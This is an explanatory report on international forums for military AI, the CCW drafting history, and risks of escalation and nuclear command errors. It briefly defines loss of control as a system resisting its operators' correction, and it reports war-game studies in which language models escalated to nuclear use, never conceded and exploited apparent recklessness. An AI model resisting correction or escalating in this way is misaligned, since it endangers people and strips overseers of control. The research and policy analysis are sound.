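# Escalation, Nuclear Command and Loss of Control in International Military AI Forums

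## Which forums deal with military AI, and which dangers are at issue?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use to sort intelligence, spot objects in images, predict an opponent's moves, recommend targets, or steer and fire weapons. Governments first took up one part of it, weapons that select and attack targets on their own, in 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a Geneva-based treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Discussion now takes place in at least five settings. An expert group works under the CCW. The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits bring governments together with companies and academics. The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023 and invites other states to endorse it. NATO has an AI strategy for its own members, and the United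 States and China have held direct talks on AI since 2024.

The United Nations added another venue in June 2026 with three days of informal exchanges in Geneva on AI in the military domain. *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), a commentary republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), describes the exchanges as a chance to bring the existing "patchwork" into one forum, but predicts that great-power reluctance will make this hard.

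### The three dangers

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. If an uncrewed patrol boat in a disputed strait misidentifies a coastguard cutter as an attacker and opens fire without anyone ordering it, any fighting that follows is accidental escalation. If an admiral instead sends the boat close to the other fleet as a warning, and the other side mistakes the move for the start of an assault, the escalation is inadvertent, because the admiral chose to send the boat but did not expect that response.

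Another danger concerns nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system, which contained no modern AI, reported American missiles in flight, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false. The present worry is that a state will use AI to interpret such warnings or propose a response, and that the officer on duty will have neither the time nor the grounds to doubt it. A rule that a human must make the launch decision leaves open how AI may be used to inform that decision.

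People use "loss of control" to mean two things, and diplomats often do not specify which. The first is malfunction, as when a drone swarm loses its radio link, misreads its surroundings and keeps attacking after its commander has called it back. The second is misaligned agency, in which a capable system pursues aims its operators did not intend and may resist their attempts to correct it.

### Weapons and advice, civilians and strategy

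The forums divide along two lines, and most misunderstandings about who covers what come from missing one of them.

Autonomous weapons are only one military use of AI. The *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" in those tasks. A system still counts if a person sets the parameters of the target. For example, a loitering munition that flies over a valley, looks for tanks and strikes the ones it finds fits the description, even though an officer chose the valley and the type of target.

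A decision-support system recommends, ranks or predicts but does not itself use force. For example, software might score two hundred buildings for signs of enemy use and hand the list to an officer, who orders the strike. The practical difference between advising and using force can become very small if the officer has twenty seconds for each building, though the legal and diplomatic difference remains large. The December draft calls on states to reduce automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily, but only for LAWS. A program that advises a headquarters during a crisis, or interprets warning data for a nuclear command, falls outside the group's description altogether. REAIM, the Political Declaration and NATO's strategy cover military AI more broadly, including such software.

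The other distinction is between harm to civilians and strategic risk, meaning the risk of war between major powers or of nuclear use. International humanitarian law (IHL) protects civilians and limits the weapons and methods armies can use once a war has begun, but it barely addresses whether the war should have started. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role as guardian of that law, approaches autonomous weapons in terms of harm to civilians. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two additions to the group's text: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars. The reason for the limit is that a warship remains a military object, while a bus that carried soldiers in the morning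 may be back in civilian use when the weapon arrives.

A rule can achieve its humanitarian purpose without reducing the risk of nuclear escalation. For example, an autonomous weapon might destroy a rival's early-warning radar on the second day of a border war. The strike would satisfy both of the ICRC's proposals and need not kill any civilians, but the rival might conclude that a nuclear attack was about to follow.

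The Geneva group has not excluded such concerns, though its work has focused mainly on the conduct of attacks. *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, from the policy observatory Digital Watch, lists "international security challenges" among the group's topics alongside humanitarian ones, and the Convention's preamble refers to détente and building confidence among states.

### The CCW: a framework with protocols

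States adopted the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980) in Geneva on 10 October 1980. It deals with conventional arms, a term that excludes nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The convention entered into force on 2 December 1983 and has 128 parties, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's official status record, *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' membership list, *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, includes every nuclear-armed state except North Korea. Iran is not a party either, and Egypt signed in 1981 but has never ratified.

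Lawyers call the CCW a framework convention. The main treaty holds general provisions about joining, amending and leaving, and the actual restrictions sit in separate protocols attached to it. There are five, as UNODA sets out:

- Protocol I bans weapons that injure by fragments which X-rays cannot detect.
- Protocol II, which states amended in 1996, restricts mines and booby traps.
- Protocol III restricts the use of incendiary weapons.
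- Protocol IV bans lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. States adopted it in 1995, before anyone had used such a laser in war.
- Protocol V deals with unexploded and abandoned munitions.

A state that joins the Convention must accept at least two of its protocols and may decline the rest. The United States ratified the Convention in 1995 but accepted the protocol on incendiary weapons only in January 2009. This design lets governments take part without accepting every rule, which helps explain why the major military powers are members. A future protocol on autonomous weapons would likewise bind only the states that accepted it, and it would enter into force six months after twenty states had consented.

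Article 8 lets any party propose a protocol on a further category of conventional weapons. If a majority of the parties agrees, the UN Secretary-General must convene a conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, puts that majority at 65 parties and presents this route as a way to start negotiations. The conference might still not adopt a protocol. The treaty sets no voting rule for adopting one, requiring only that it be adopted "in the same manner as this Convention". According to the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance*, all parties must agree to a new protocol. CCW meetings work by consensus, so a decision passes only if no party objects.

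In 2013 the parties to the Convention agreed to hold informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons, which took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The Fifth Review Conference, one of a series the parties hold every five years, set up a formal expert group in 2016, and the group first met in November 2017. States outside the Convention, international organisations and non-governmental groups may attend. By 2019 the group had agreed eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies fully to such weapons. Over the next two years it failed to agree on a substantive report.

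In 2023 the group received a new mandate to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", which could mean a treaty or something weaker. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put forward a rolling text, which he revised after each round. According to the machine-made transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he reported that the group had met formally for thirty days over three years and had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

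### The other forums

The Netherlands hosted the first REAIM summit in The Hague in February 2023, South Korea hosted the second in 2024, and Spain hosted the third in A Coruña in February 2026. States take part alongside industry, academia and civil society, according to the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), which has advised all three hosts. Each summit ends with an outcome document that governments may choose whether to endorse. UNIDIR's director told the A Coruña meeting that REAIM was at an inflection point. UN processes on military AI are growing, and UNIDIR wants them and REAIM to fit together.

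The Political Declaration dates from the same year as REAIM and covers the same broad subject, but it is a single text listing practices for responsible military use of AI. The United States drafted and revised it before other governments signed up, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. NATO's AI strategy, which the allies adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, addresses how members should develop and use AI in common defence. The US–China channel is the smallest of the five and the only one built around two nuclear rivals. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

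| Forum | Begun | Members | Legal force | How decisions are taken | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW expert group | Set up 2016, first met 2017 | 128 parties to the CCW; others may attend | Reports bind nobody; a protocol would bind the states that accept it | Consensus | Lethal autonomous weapons |
| REAIM summits | 2023 | No fixed membership; states, industry, academia, civil society | None | Each state chooses whether to endorse the outcome document | Military AI in general |
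| Political Declaration | 2023 | More than 50 endorsing states | None | Each state chooses whether to endorse | Military use of AI and autonomy |
| NATO | Alliance 1949; AI strategy 2021, revised 2024 | 32 allies | The founding treaty binds; the AI strategy is a political commitment | Consensus | AI in allied defence |
| US–China channel | 2024 | Two governments | None | Both must agree | AI risks, including nuclear launch decisions |

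### What each kind of text obliges a state to do

A protocol legally binds the states that accept it. To accept one, a state must formally deposit its consent with the UN Secretary-General, which generally requires prior action by its parliament, according to ICRC guidance. The state must then obey the rules in armed conflict and teach them to its forces. Withdrawal takes effect after a year, but a state at war when the year ends remains bound until the conflict is over. If one party to a conflict has not accepted a protocol, those that have must still follow it in their relations with one another.

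A binding treaty can still lack any means of checking compliance. When China signed the Convention in 1981, its government complained that the treaty "fails to provide for supervision or verification of any violation", which it said weakened the treaty's binding force. France and Italy also regretted this gap. West Germany had proposed a committee of experts to investigate alleged breaches, but the negotiators could not agree on it.

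Endorsing a political declaration creates no legal duty. A government can endorse one without asking its parliament and later abandon it without breaking any treaty, though it risks embarrassment and the trust of its partners. Declarations can still matter, because a ministry that has publicly promised to test its systems has a reason to write testing into its procurement rules, and its critics can quote the promise. A declaration may also restate duties that already bind the state. For example, a state that abandons a declaration promising respect for humanitarian law is still bound by that law.

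An alliance strategy sits between the two. NATO's allies agree on it by consensus and carry it out through national policy, shared standards and joint planning. Armies that expect to fight together have practical reasons to follow it, and an ally that ignores it will face criticism from the others in Brussels. But the strategy does not bind adversaries, and escalation always involves at least two sides.

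A text's wording matters as well as its legal status. In the December draft, states "shall refrain" from manufacturing autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, but they only "should ensure" human judgement and control through the listed measures. If the draft became a treaty, the first provision would be a legal duty, while the second would remain close to advice.

The main dispute in Geneva is whether there will be a treaty on autonomous weapons. At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia argued that existing law already fully covers these weapons, that they can reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes. Austria replied that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would resolve nothing. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that on 21 November the Review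 Conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature. Nearly 100 states had wanted a binding treaty quickly, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Under the consensus rule, any one of the three could have blocked it.

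## How could military AI start or widen a war, and how good is the evidence?

Military AI could help start a war that neither government wanted. Machines can fight faster than officials can talk, or send a signal that the other side misreads. Warning software can report an attack that is not happening, and people can believe it too readily. AI can also guide conventional strikes onto sensors that a rival relies on for nuclear warning, and make that rival doubt whether its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike. The evidence ranges from a false alarm in 1983 to war games between chatbots, and some of it is only loosely related to how governments behave.

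### From an incident to a war

Suppose two navies patrol a strait with uncrewed boats programmed to return fire within a second. One boat's software mistakes a flare for a shot, and the boat fires. The opposing boats shoot back, others join in to defend them, and a dozen are sinking before either defence minister hears about the flare. The escalation is accidental, but each minister sees only that the other fleet has attacked. Commanders can write restraint into the software, but a boat that waits for permission may lose to one that does not, so both sides have a reason to shorten the delay.

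Diplomacy takes time. President Kennedy's advisers spent 43 hours in recorded meetings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, according to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of language models in simulated nuclear crises. Several advisers first favoured air strikes, but the group settled on a naval blockade.

Financial markets offer a civilian parallel. On 6 May 2010, automated programs sold into a falling American market, and at its lowest point the Dow Jones index was down about 9%, with much of the drop coming in a few minutes. Prices began to recover after a safety mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in one important futures contract for five seconds, but rival navies have no shared institution that could impose such a pause.

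Even when events move more slowly, the actions of uncrewed systems are hard to interpret. A captain who steers a crewed warship towards another navy risks the lives on board, and the other side takes that risk as a sign of intent. When an uncrewed boat does the same, the other government cannot tell whether a minister ordered the approach, an officer drew the patrol area too wide, or the software failed. Even if the government that sent the boat knows it was a fault, it may not be able to convince anyone, because a government testing its rival's defences would offer the same excuse.

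Sensors that serve both conventional and nuclear forces create a different problem. An early-warning radar can also help air defences track conventional missiles, so an air force may strike it only to clear a path for its bombers. The strike can still look like the prelude to a nuclear attack, as in the earlier border-war example. AI makes such a strike more likely if software ranks targets by military value, because a large radar scores highly. When the list takes only minutes to compile, someone who knows the radar's nuclear role has little chance to take it off.

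In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar station at Armavir, though it is unclear what part AI played. American officials privately worried about Moscow's reaction. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which is some evidence against the most alarming version of the argument. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons with which to follow up such a strike, so the same damage from American drones would have looked very different to Russia.

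A state that fears losing its nuclear arsenal can make war more likely before anyone has fired. States with few nuclear weapons protect them mainly by hiding them, on trucks that move between forests or in submarines. Software that searches satellite images and sonar recordings might one day find enough of these weapons for a rival to consider destroying them all at once. The weaker state can respond by scattering its launchers, letting junior commanders launch, or planning to fire as soon as it receives a warning, all of which make a mistake more dangerous. It may do this even if the software doesn't work, because it can't inspect the rival's secret programmes and plans around what it fears. This argument is largely theoretical. In Payne's simulations, the only deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war came in a scenario about fear of a first strike, but a chatbot made that choice.

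### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a warning system examines a million suspicious events, of which one in 10,000 is a real attack. The system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless events. It would sound 99 correct alarms for the 100 attacks and 9,999 false alarms for the 999,900 harmless events. Just under 1% of its alarms would be correct, even though most people would call the system 99% accurate.

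If p is the share of events that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the general rule is:

P(attack, given an alarm) = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

No state has ever fired nuclear missiles at another, so nobody knows the true value of p, and the figures here are only illustrative. But the formula shows why false alarms are most dangerous in a crisis, when leaders already believe an attack is more likely. If they think one suspicious event in 100 would be an attack, the same alarm from the same equipment implies a 50% chance of one.

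A second sensor helps if it fails for different reasons. With the original base rate and the same error rates, the probability of an attack is 1% after one alarm, about 50% after two independent alarms and 99% after three. A duty officer who checks the alarm against radar and common sense acts as another sensor. Suppose the officer dismisses 95% of false alarms and 10% of real ones. About 500 false reports and 89 true ones then reach the general, so about 15% of the reports are of real attacks. The officer also dismisses ten real attacks, which is why armed forces do not simply train officers to doubt every alarm.

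If the officer trusts the machine and passes on every warning, the chance that a reported attack is real is still only 1%. A general who doesn't know this may count the machine's warning and the officer's endorsement as two independent confirmations, and would then put the chance at about 50%.

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also knew that the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. He told his superiors it was a malfunction, and the later explanation was sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Tension was unusually high because the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and Petrov later admitted that he had been far from certain. The incident is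 good evidence that warning systems fail in ways their designers did not expect and that one officer's doubts can matter. It is weaker evidence about AI, which the system did not use. A modern classifier might attach a confidence score to its warning, but developers have no recordings of real nuclear attacks to train it on, and even a 99% score on simulated missiles would be little evidence that it could interpret unusual sunlight correctly.

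### When people believe the machine

Automation bias can turn a wrong output into a wrong decision. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) tested it by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify military aircraft, with some participants receiving advice from an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could do harm. But the participants were members of the public, and no lives were at stake in their choices.

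Accidents provide better evidence about serving personnel than surveys do. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew had little time to question the classification. Nobody can say how far the deaths were due to trust in the software rather than to time pressure or poor communications.

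Press reports in September 2026 suggested that an AI error had almost caused a war between the United States and China. They trace back to a CNN story, Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), about an incident that spring, during the war with Iran. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the cargo included components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military.

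Four unnamed sources told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two that aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the report and found the error. The format seems to have mattered because it made the chatbot's guess look like an assessment that analysts had already checked. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes the format as one that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that several sources also told CNN that younger analysts were more likely to trust such tools without enough scrutiny.

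The account rests on one detailed CNN report from anonymous sources. The Pentagon and the regional command that supplied the original intelligence did not respond to CNN, which could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. The claim that the error "almost started a war" is weaker, because it is one source's judgement, and The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* inflated it to "World War III". A similar mistake happened without AI in 1993, when American intelligence wrongly accused a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical-weapons ingredients to Iran. The ship spent weeks at sea, inspectors found no such chemicals, and Beijing protested angrily, but no fighting followed. The 2026 case shows that an AI error can reach armed people who prepare to act on it, and that a late human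 check can still stop it. Any claim about how China would have responded to a boarding is a guess. The CCW draft's wording on automation bias would not have applied, since no autonomous weapon was involved.

### War games with human players

In a war game, players act as governments or commanders responding to an invented crisis. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes one run by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, about a future conflict in East Asia in which both sides had autonomous weapons. Players switched their systems to more autonomous settings to show resolve, and the speed of those systems then led to inadvertent escalation. This closely matches the strait example. Because it was a single game, it can show that experienced people might escalate by accident in this way, but not how often they would.

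By contrast, Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) suggests that drones can limit escalation. He had military players respond to similar crises in which some lost a crewed aircraft and others lost a drone. Those who lost a drone retaliated with more restraint because they had no dead aircrew to avenge. But the drones had remote human pilots, and he did not test machines on both sides firing at each other faster than anyone could intervene. The two studies are compatible, since losing a drone may limit escalation when leaders have time to react, and autonomous fire may take that time away.

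### War games with language models

Researchers have also had language models play national leaders in simulated crises. In the best-known early study, published in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an unrefined version of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 run several invented nations at once. Most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases a game ended in nuclear use. As a possible explanation, the researchers suggested that models learn partly from scholarship on international relations, which devotes more attention to how crises escalate than to how they calm down. In another 2024 study, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with more than a hundred national-security experts in a US–China game without nuclear options. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted with changes in the scenario. The models in both studies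 are now long out of date.

Payne, of King's College London, tested newer models in February 2026: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, with each model leading a nuclear-armed power against another model or a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides simultaneously chose from thirty options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and announced an intention that did not have to match the action. Every game included nuclear signalling, such as alerts or displays of force. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

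| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages come from only fourteen appearances per model, counting both sides of the game each model played against itself, so 7% is one game and 14% is two. Gemini's all-out war was deliberate. In his main text, Payne attributes both of GPT-5.2's to a rule that mimicked accidents by occasionally replacing a chosen action with a more violent one, though some of his footnotes describe them as deliberate.

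The models' general reluctance to back down is harder to dismiss. Eight of the thirty options were concessions of some kind, and no model ever chose one, even when losing. Payne could observe what followed 268 nuclear-level actions, and the opponent backed down after only 25% of them. The simulated accidents also illustrate how signals can be ambiguous. Accidents occurred in 86% of games, and only the side that had one knew it was unintended. Some models chose to exploit the impression of recklessness it gave.

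The design of Payne's games encouraged some of the models' choices. He based the two states loosely on the Cold War superpowers and gave one a risk-tolerant leader, whom the briefing described as unpredictable, so some of the unpredictable play followed from the script. In a scenario about a rising power, the model was told that its opportunity might not come again. Twelve games had a deadline, and defeat on the last turn was final. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in all of those with one. Payne takes this as a warning that a model which looks safe under one framing may not be safe under another, though he concedes that he could not fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

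A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), found far less nuclear use. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that tests models, gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios. They varied which country the model was advising and how the danger was worded, asked each question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, conventional threats or force, or nuclear threats or force. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

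GPT-5.2, which was tested in both studies, used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games but recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of Jensen and colleagues' escalation answers. The difference probably comes from the set-up. Payne's models played to win, had a memory of past betrayals, and could be losing with one turn left. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single piece of advice, with no opponent and no history. If the set-up can change the results that much, neither figure measures a fixed tendency towards nuclear war.

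When models were asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts. DeepSeek-V3.2, the least consistent model, gave a mixture of nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations on 42% of prompts, so a staff officer who asked it once might report a nuclear option that it would not recommend on a second attempt. Answers also varied by country, with nuclear options making up 31% of answers for North Korea and about 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this gap bias, and they point out that some of it may reflect real doctrine. They also cite an evaluation by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

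These games provide little direct evidence about how states would behave. No government has said that it lets a chatbot choose between war and peace, and real leaders have staff, allies, families, and voters or rival generals to consider. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models', so nobody can tell whether 23% is high. Their multiple-choice format left out private messages, consulting allies and asking for more information, which a cautious adviser would probably suggest first. When they repeated a sample of the questions with "None of the above" as an option, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. The results also apply only to the versions tested. They are most useful as a check on decision-support software, because they give a ministry good reason to distrust a single answer from any of these models.

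### How AI might steady a crisis

The false-warning calculation also supports the case for AI. If better software cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% and still caught 99% of attacks, false alarms in the million-event example would fall from 9,999 to 100, and about half of all alarms would be real attacks. In 1983, software that compared satellite and radar data might have shown at once that only the satellites were reporting missiles, which Petrov had to work out under pressure. Such an improvement is hard to prove, though. To measure a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, developers need tens of thousands of realistic harmless events, including unusual ones. The detection rate is even harder to measure because they have no real attacks to test against.

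Models can also advise restraint. In Payne's games, Claude argued for both restraint and escalation, using arguments that human advisers have also made. In one game, it recognised that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for the start of an attack, and chose to de-escalate. In another, it recognised a dangerous spiral but launched a large nuclear campaign anyway, arguing that backing down would look weak.

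Automation might also strengthen deterrence. Payne cites an experiment by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz (2025) which suggests that a nuclear threat may be more credible when an automated system stands behind it, because people have less power to back out. But if the threat fails or the system misreads the situation, the automation that made the threat credible also prevents anyone from calling off the attack.

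The strongest argument for AI in a crisis is that it could give leaders more time. If software finds the relevant intercept in seconds instead of hours, they have longer to question it or use a hotline. But the extra time helps only if they use it that way, and a commander who expects the other side to move quickly may use ten extra minutes to prepare a strike. According to Ynet, the American military wants AI partly to make decisions faster, because it fears falling behind China.

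## What does the CCW text say about unintended engagements and escalation?

The expert group's text contains very little on escalation. In the December 2025 version, the words "escalation" and "nuclear" do not appear, and the phrase "unintended engagements" appears once, as a reason to give soldiers clear interfaces, instructions and training.

The report that the group adopted on 4 September 2026 also seems to leave out escalation. A week later the chair, Robert in den Bosch, told the committee preparing the Review Conference that the report covered a characterisation of the weapons, the application of humanitarian law, control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. According to the United Nations transcript, neither he nor any delegate who discussed the report that morning mentioned escalation or nuclear weapons. Nobody mentioned unintended engagements either,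 so the transcript doesn't show whether that phrase survived the last night of drafting.

Some clauses could still slow an escalation without naming it. At least one of them disappeared that night.

### From rolling text to final report

In den Bosch first proposed a rolling text that synthesised states' suggestions at the group's second session of 2024. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* dates the version for the March 2025 session to 26 November 2024 and the next full revision to 12 May 2025. The draft had five parts, which delegates called boxes, covering which weapons the text applies to, the general law, prohibitions and human control, precautions before and during use, and accountability. In September 2025 the group spent much of its time on the first box. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, reported that it ended the week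 on wording from the ICRC about a weapon's "critical functions". In this debate the term means identifying, selecting and engaging a target.

The chair issued further versions in December 2025 and June 2026. On 7 July he turned the boxes into numbered paragraphs of a draft final report, and on 3 September he circulated a revision of that draft. Paragraph numbers changed between drafts, so a reference to "paragraph 36" is ambiguous without the draft's date.

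| Version | What bears on accidents and escalation |
|---|---|
| 12 May 2025 | Limits targets to objects that are military by nature |
| 18 December 2025 | One mention of "unintended engagements"; limits on duration, area and number of engagements; no significant change of mission parameters without a human; deactivation or self-destruction |
| 5 June 2026 | Includes predictability, reliability and traceability |
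| 7 July 2026 (draft report) | Adds explainability to those three; the limit to objects military by nature has gone |
| 3 September 2026 (revised draft) | The paragraph on manufacture has gone |
| 4 September 2026 (final report) | Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability have gone, and so has the limit on a system changing its own mission |

The May and July entries rest on the ICRC working paper, and the June and final ones on what delegates told the preparatory committee.

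### Where "unintended engagements" comes from

The phrase "unintended engagements" is American and appears in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive's stated purpose is to reduce the chance and the consequences of failures that could lead to such engagements. The Pentagon defines them as uses of force against people or objects that its operators did not intend to target, including excessive collateral damage. The directive's safeguards include realistic testing, training, and controls that a trained operator can readily understand. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), President Trump ordered another update in June 2026.

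In a 2018 working paper on human–machine interaction for the CCW expert group in Geneva, the United States argued that weapons should carry out their commanders' intentions and that states should take practical steps to reduce the risk of unintended engagements. The group's 2019 report named unintended engagements among the risks that states should consider when they develop autonomous weapons, along with "loss of control of the system", proliferation and acquisition by terrorists. It also recommended training, doctrine and understandable interfaces.

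The fifth box of the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS includes those three remedies. Under paragraph 3, states should promote accountability and "mitigate the risk of unintended engagements" by providing understandable interfaces, guidance, and training in what the system can and cannot do. The wording closely resembles the directive's, though this doesn't prove who proposed the sentence. Unlike the directive, the draft doesn't mention loss of control.

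The parties to the Convention endorsed the group's eleven guiding principles in 2019, as Digital Watch records. Under these principles, humanitarian law applies in full and humans remain responsible, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. States should use the weapons within a responsible chain of command, check new ones for legality, and protect them against hacking and theft. Diplomats should not describe the technology as if it were a person or hamper its peaceful uses. The principle most relevant to escalation makes risk assessment part of design, testing and deployment, but leaves each state to decide which risks to assess. India told the preparatory committee that the 2026 elements build on these principles and make them concrete.

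"Unintended engagement" covers accidental escalation, as when the boat in the strait mistakes a flare for a shot, but not inadvertent escalation. If a commander orders an autonomous weapon to destroy a rival's early-warning radar, the engagement is intended even if he didn't mean to escalate.

The remedies also apply only within a state's own armed forces. Training may prevent the shot at the flare, but once the boat has fired, its government urgently needs to convince the other government that the shot was a mistake. The December draft has no provision for that. It requires states to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents, but only incidents that may involve violations of humanitarian law, and it doesn't require them to share the findings.

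Campaigners saw the same paragraph mainly as a matter of accountability. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed it but insisted that accountability means little unless people have meaningful control over the weapon.

### Clauses that could slow an escalation

The useful clauses of the December draft are in paragraph 7 of the third box, which lists measures that states "should" take to keep human judgement and control.

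**Duration, area and number of engagements.** States should limit the types of target, the length and geographical scope of an operation, and how many engagements a system can undertake on its own. Such limits reduce the opportunities for error. If a system misjudges a share q of its encounters, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in n encounters is:

P(at least one mistake) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

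If a patrol boat misjudges one encounter in 1,000 and meets 1,000 vessels on a long patrol, the chance of at least one mistake is about 63%. On a shorter patrol in quieter water, where it meets 50, the chance is about 5%. These figures assume that errors are independent, which real errors often are not. If every boat in a flotilla runs the same software, one odd reflection may fool all of them. The cap on engagements matters most in that case, because ten boats limited to one engagement each can make at most ten mistaken attacks.

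The draft sets no maximum number of engagements, so a commander could authorise a hundred and still have set a limit. The stated purpose is to let those responsible anticipate and control the weapon's "effects". In humanitarian law, that term mostly covers blast, fragments and harm to civilians, and would not normally include a rival government's reaction. A short patrol in a small area just off a rival's naval base satisfies the clause, though it may be the most provocative patrol available.

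This clause has the longest history. The group's 2023 report already recommended limits on targets, duration, geographical scope and scale. When In den Bosch presented his revised draft on 3 September 2026, he described one provision, apparently this one, as essentially the 2023 language with enough clarification to make it workable. His remarks are in the machine-generated transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

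**Changes to the mission.** States should ensure that a system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. For example, a drone might be ordered to watch a border and attack only vehicles that cross it. If its software learned during the mission that vehicles that stop near the border usually cross later, it might start attacking them before they crossed. The clause is meant to prevent that kind of change, which could turn a defensive patrol into attacks on the other side's territory without any officer deciding to launch them.

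Much depends on how states interpret "substantially". Moving a patrol line by two kilometres might be insignificant at sea but an act of war on a disputed ridge. The chair thought words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous, so his September draft used "material" instead, though a state could argue over that word just as easily. According to the United Nations transcript of the 4 September meeting, Türkiye said it read the clause as not ruling out autonomous functions within parameters that a human had already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". Returning fire is self-protection, so on that reading software that shoots back within a second complies, provided somebody approved it beforehand.

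**Deactivation.** States should ensure that a system can be deactivated in a timely manner "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The "and/or" means that either feature is enough. A commander who can switch off a swarm can stop it after a hotline call, but a swarm that only destroys itself after six hours may keep attacking until then, while ministers on both sides try to arrange a ceasefire. Where two automated systems exchange fire within seconds, even a commander who can switch one off may act too late.

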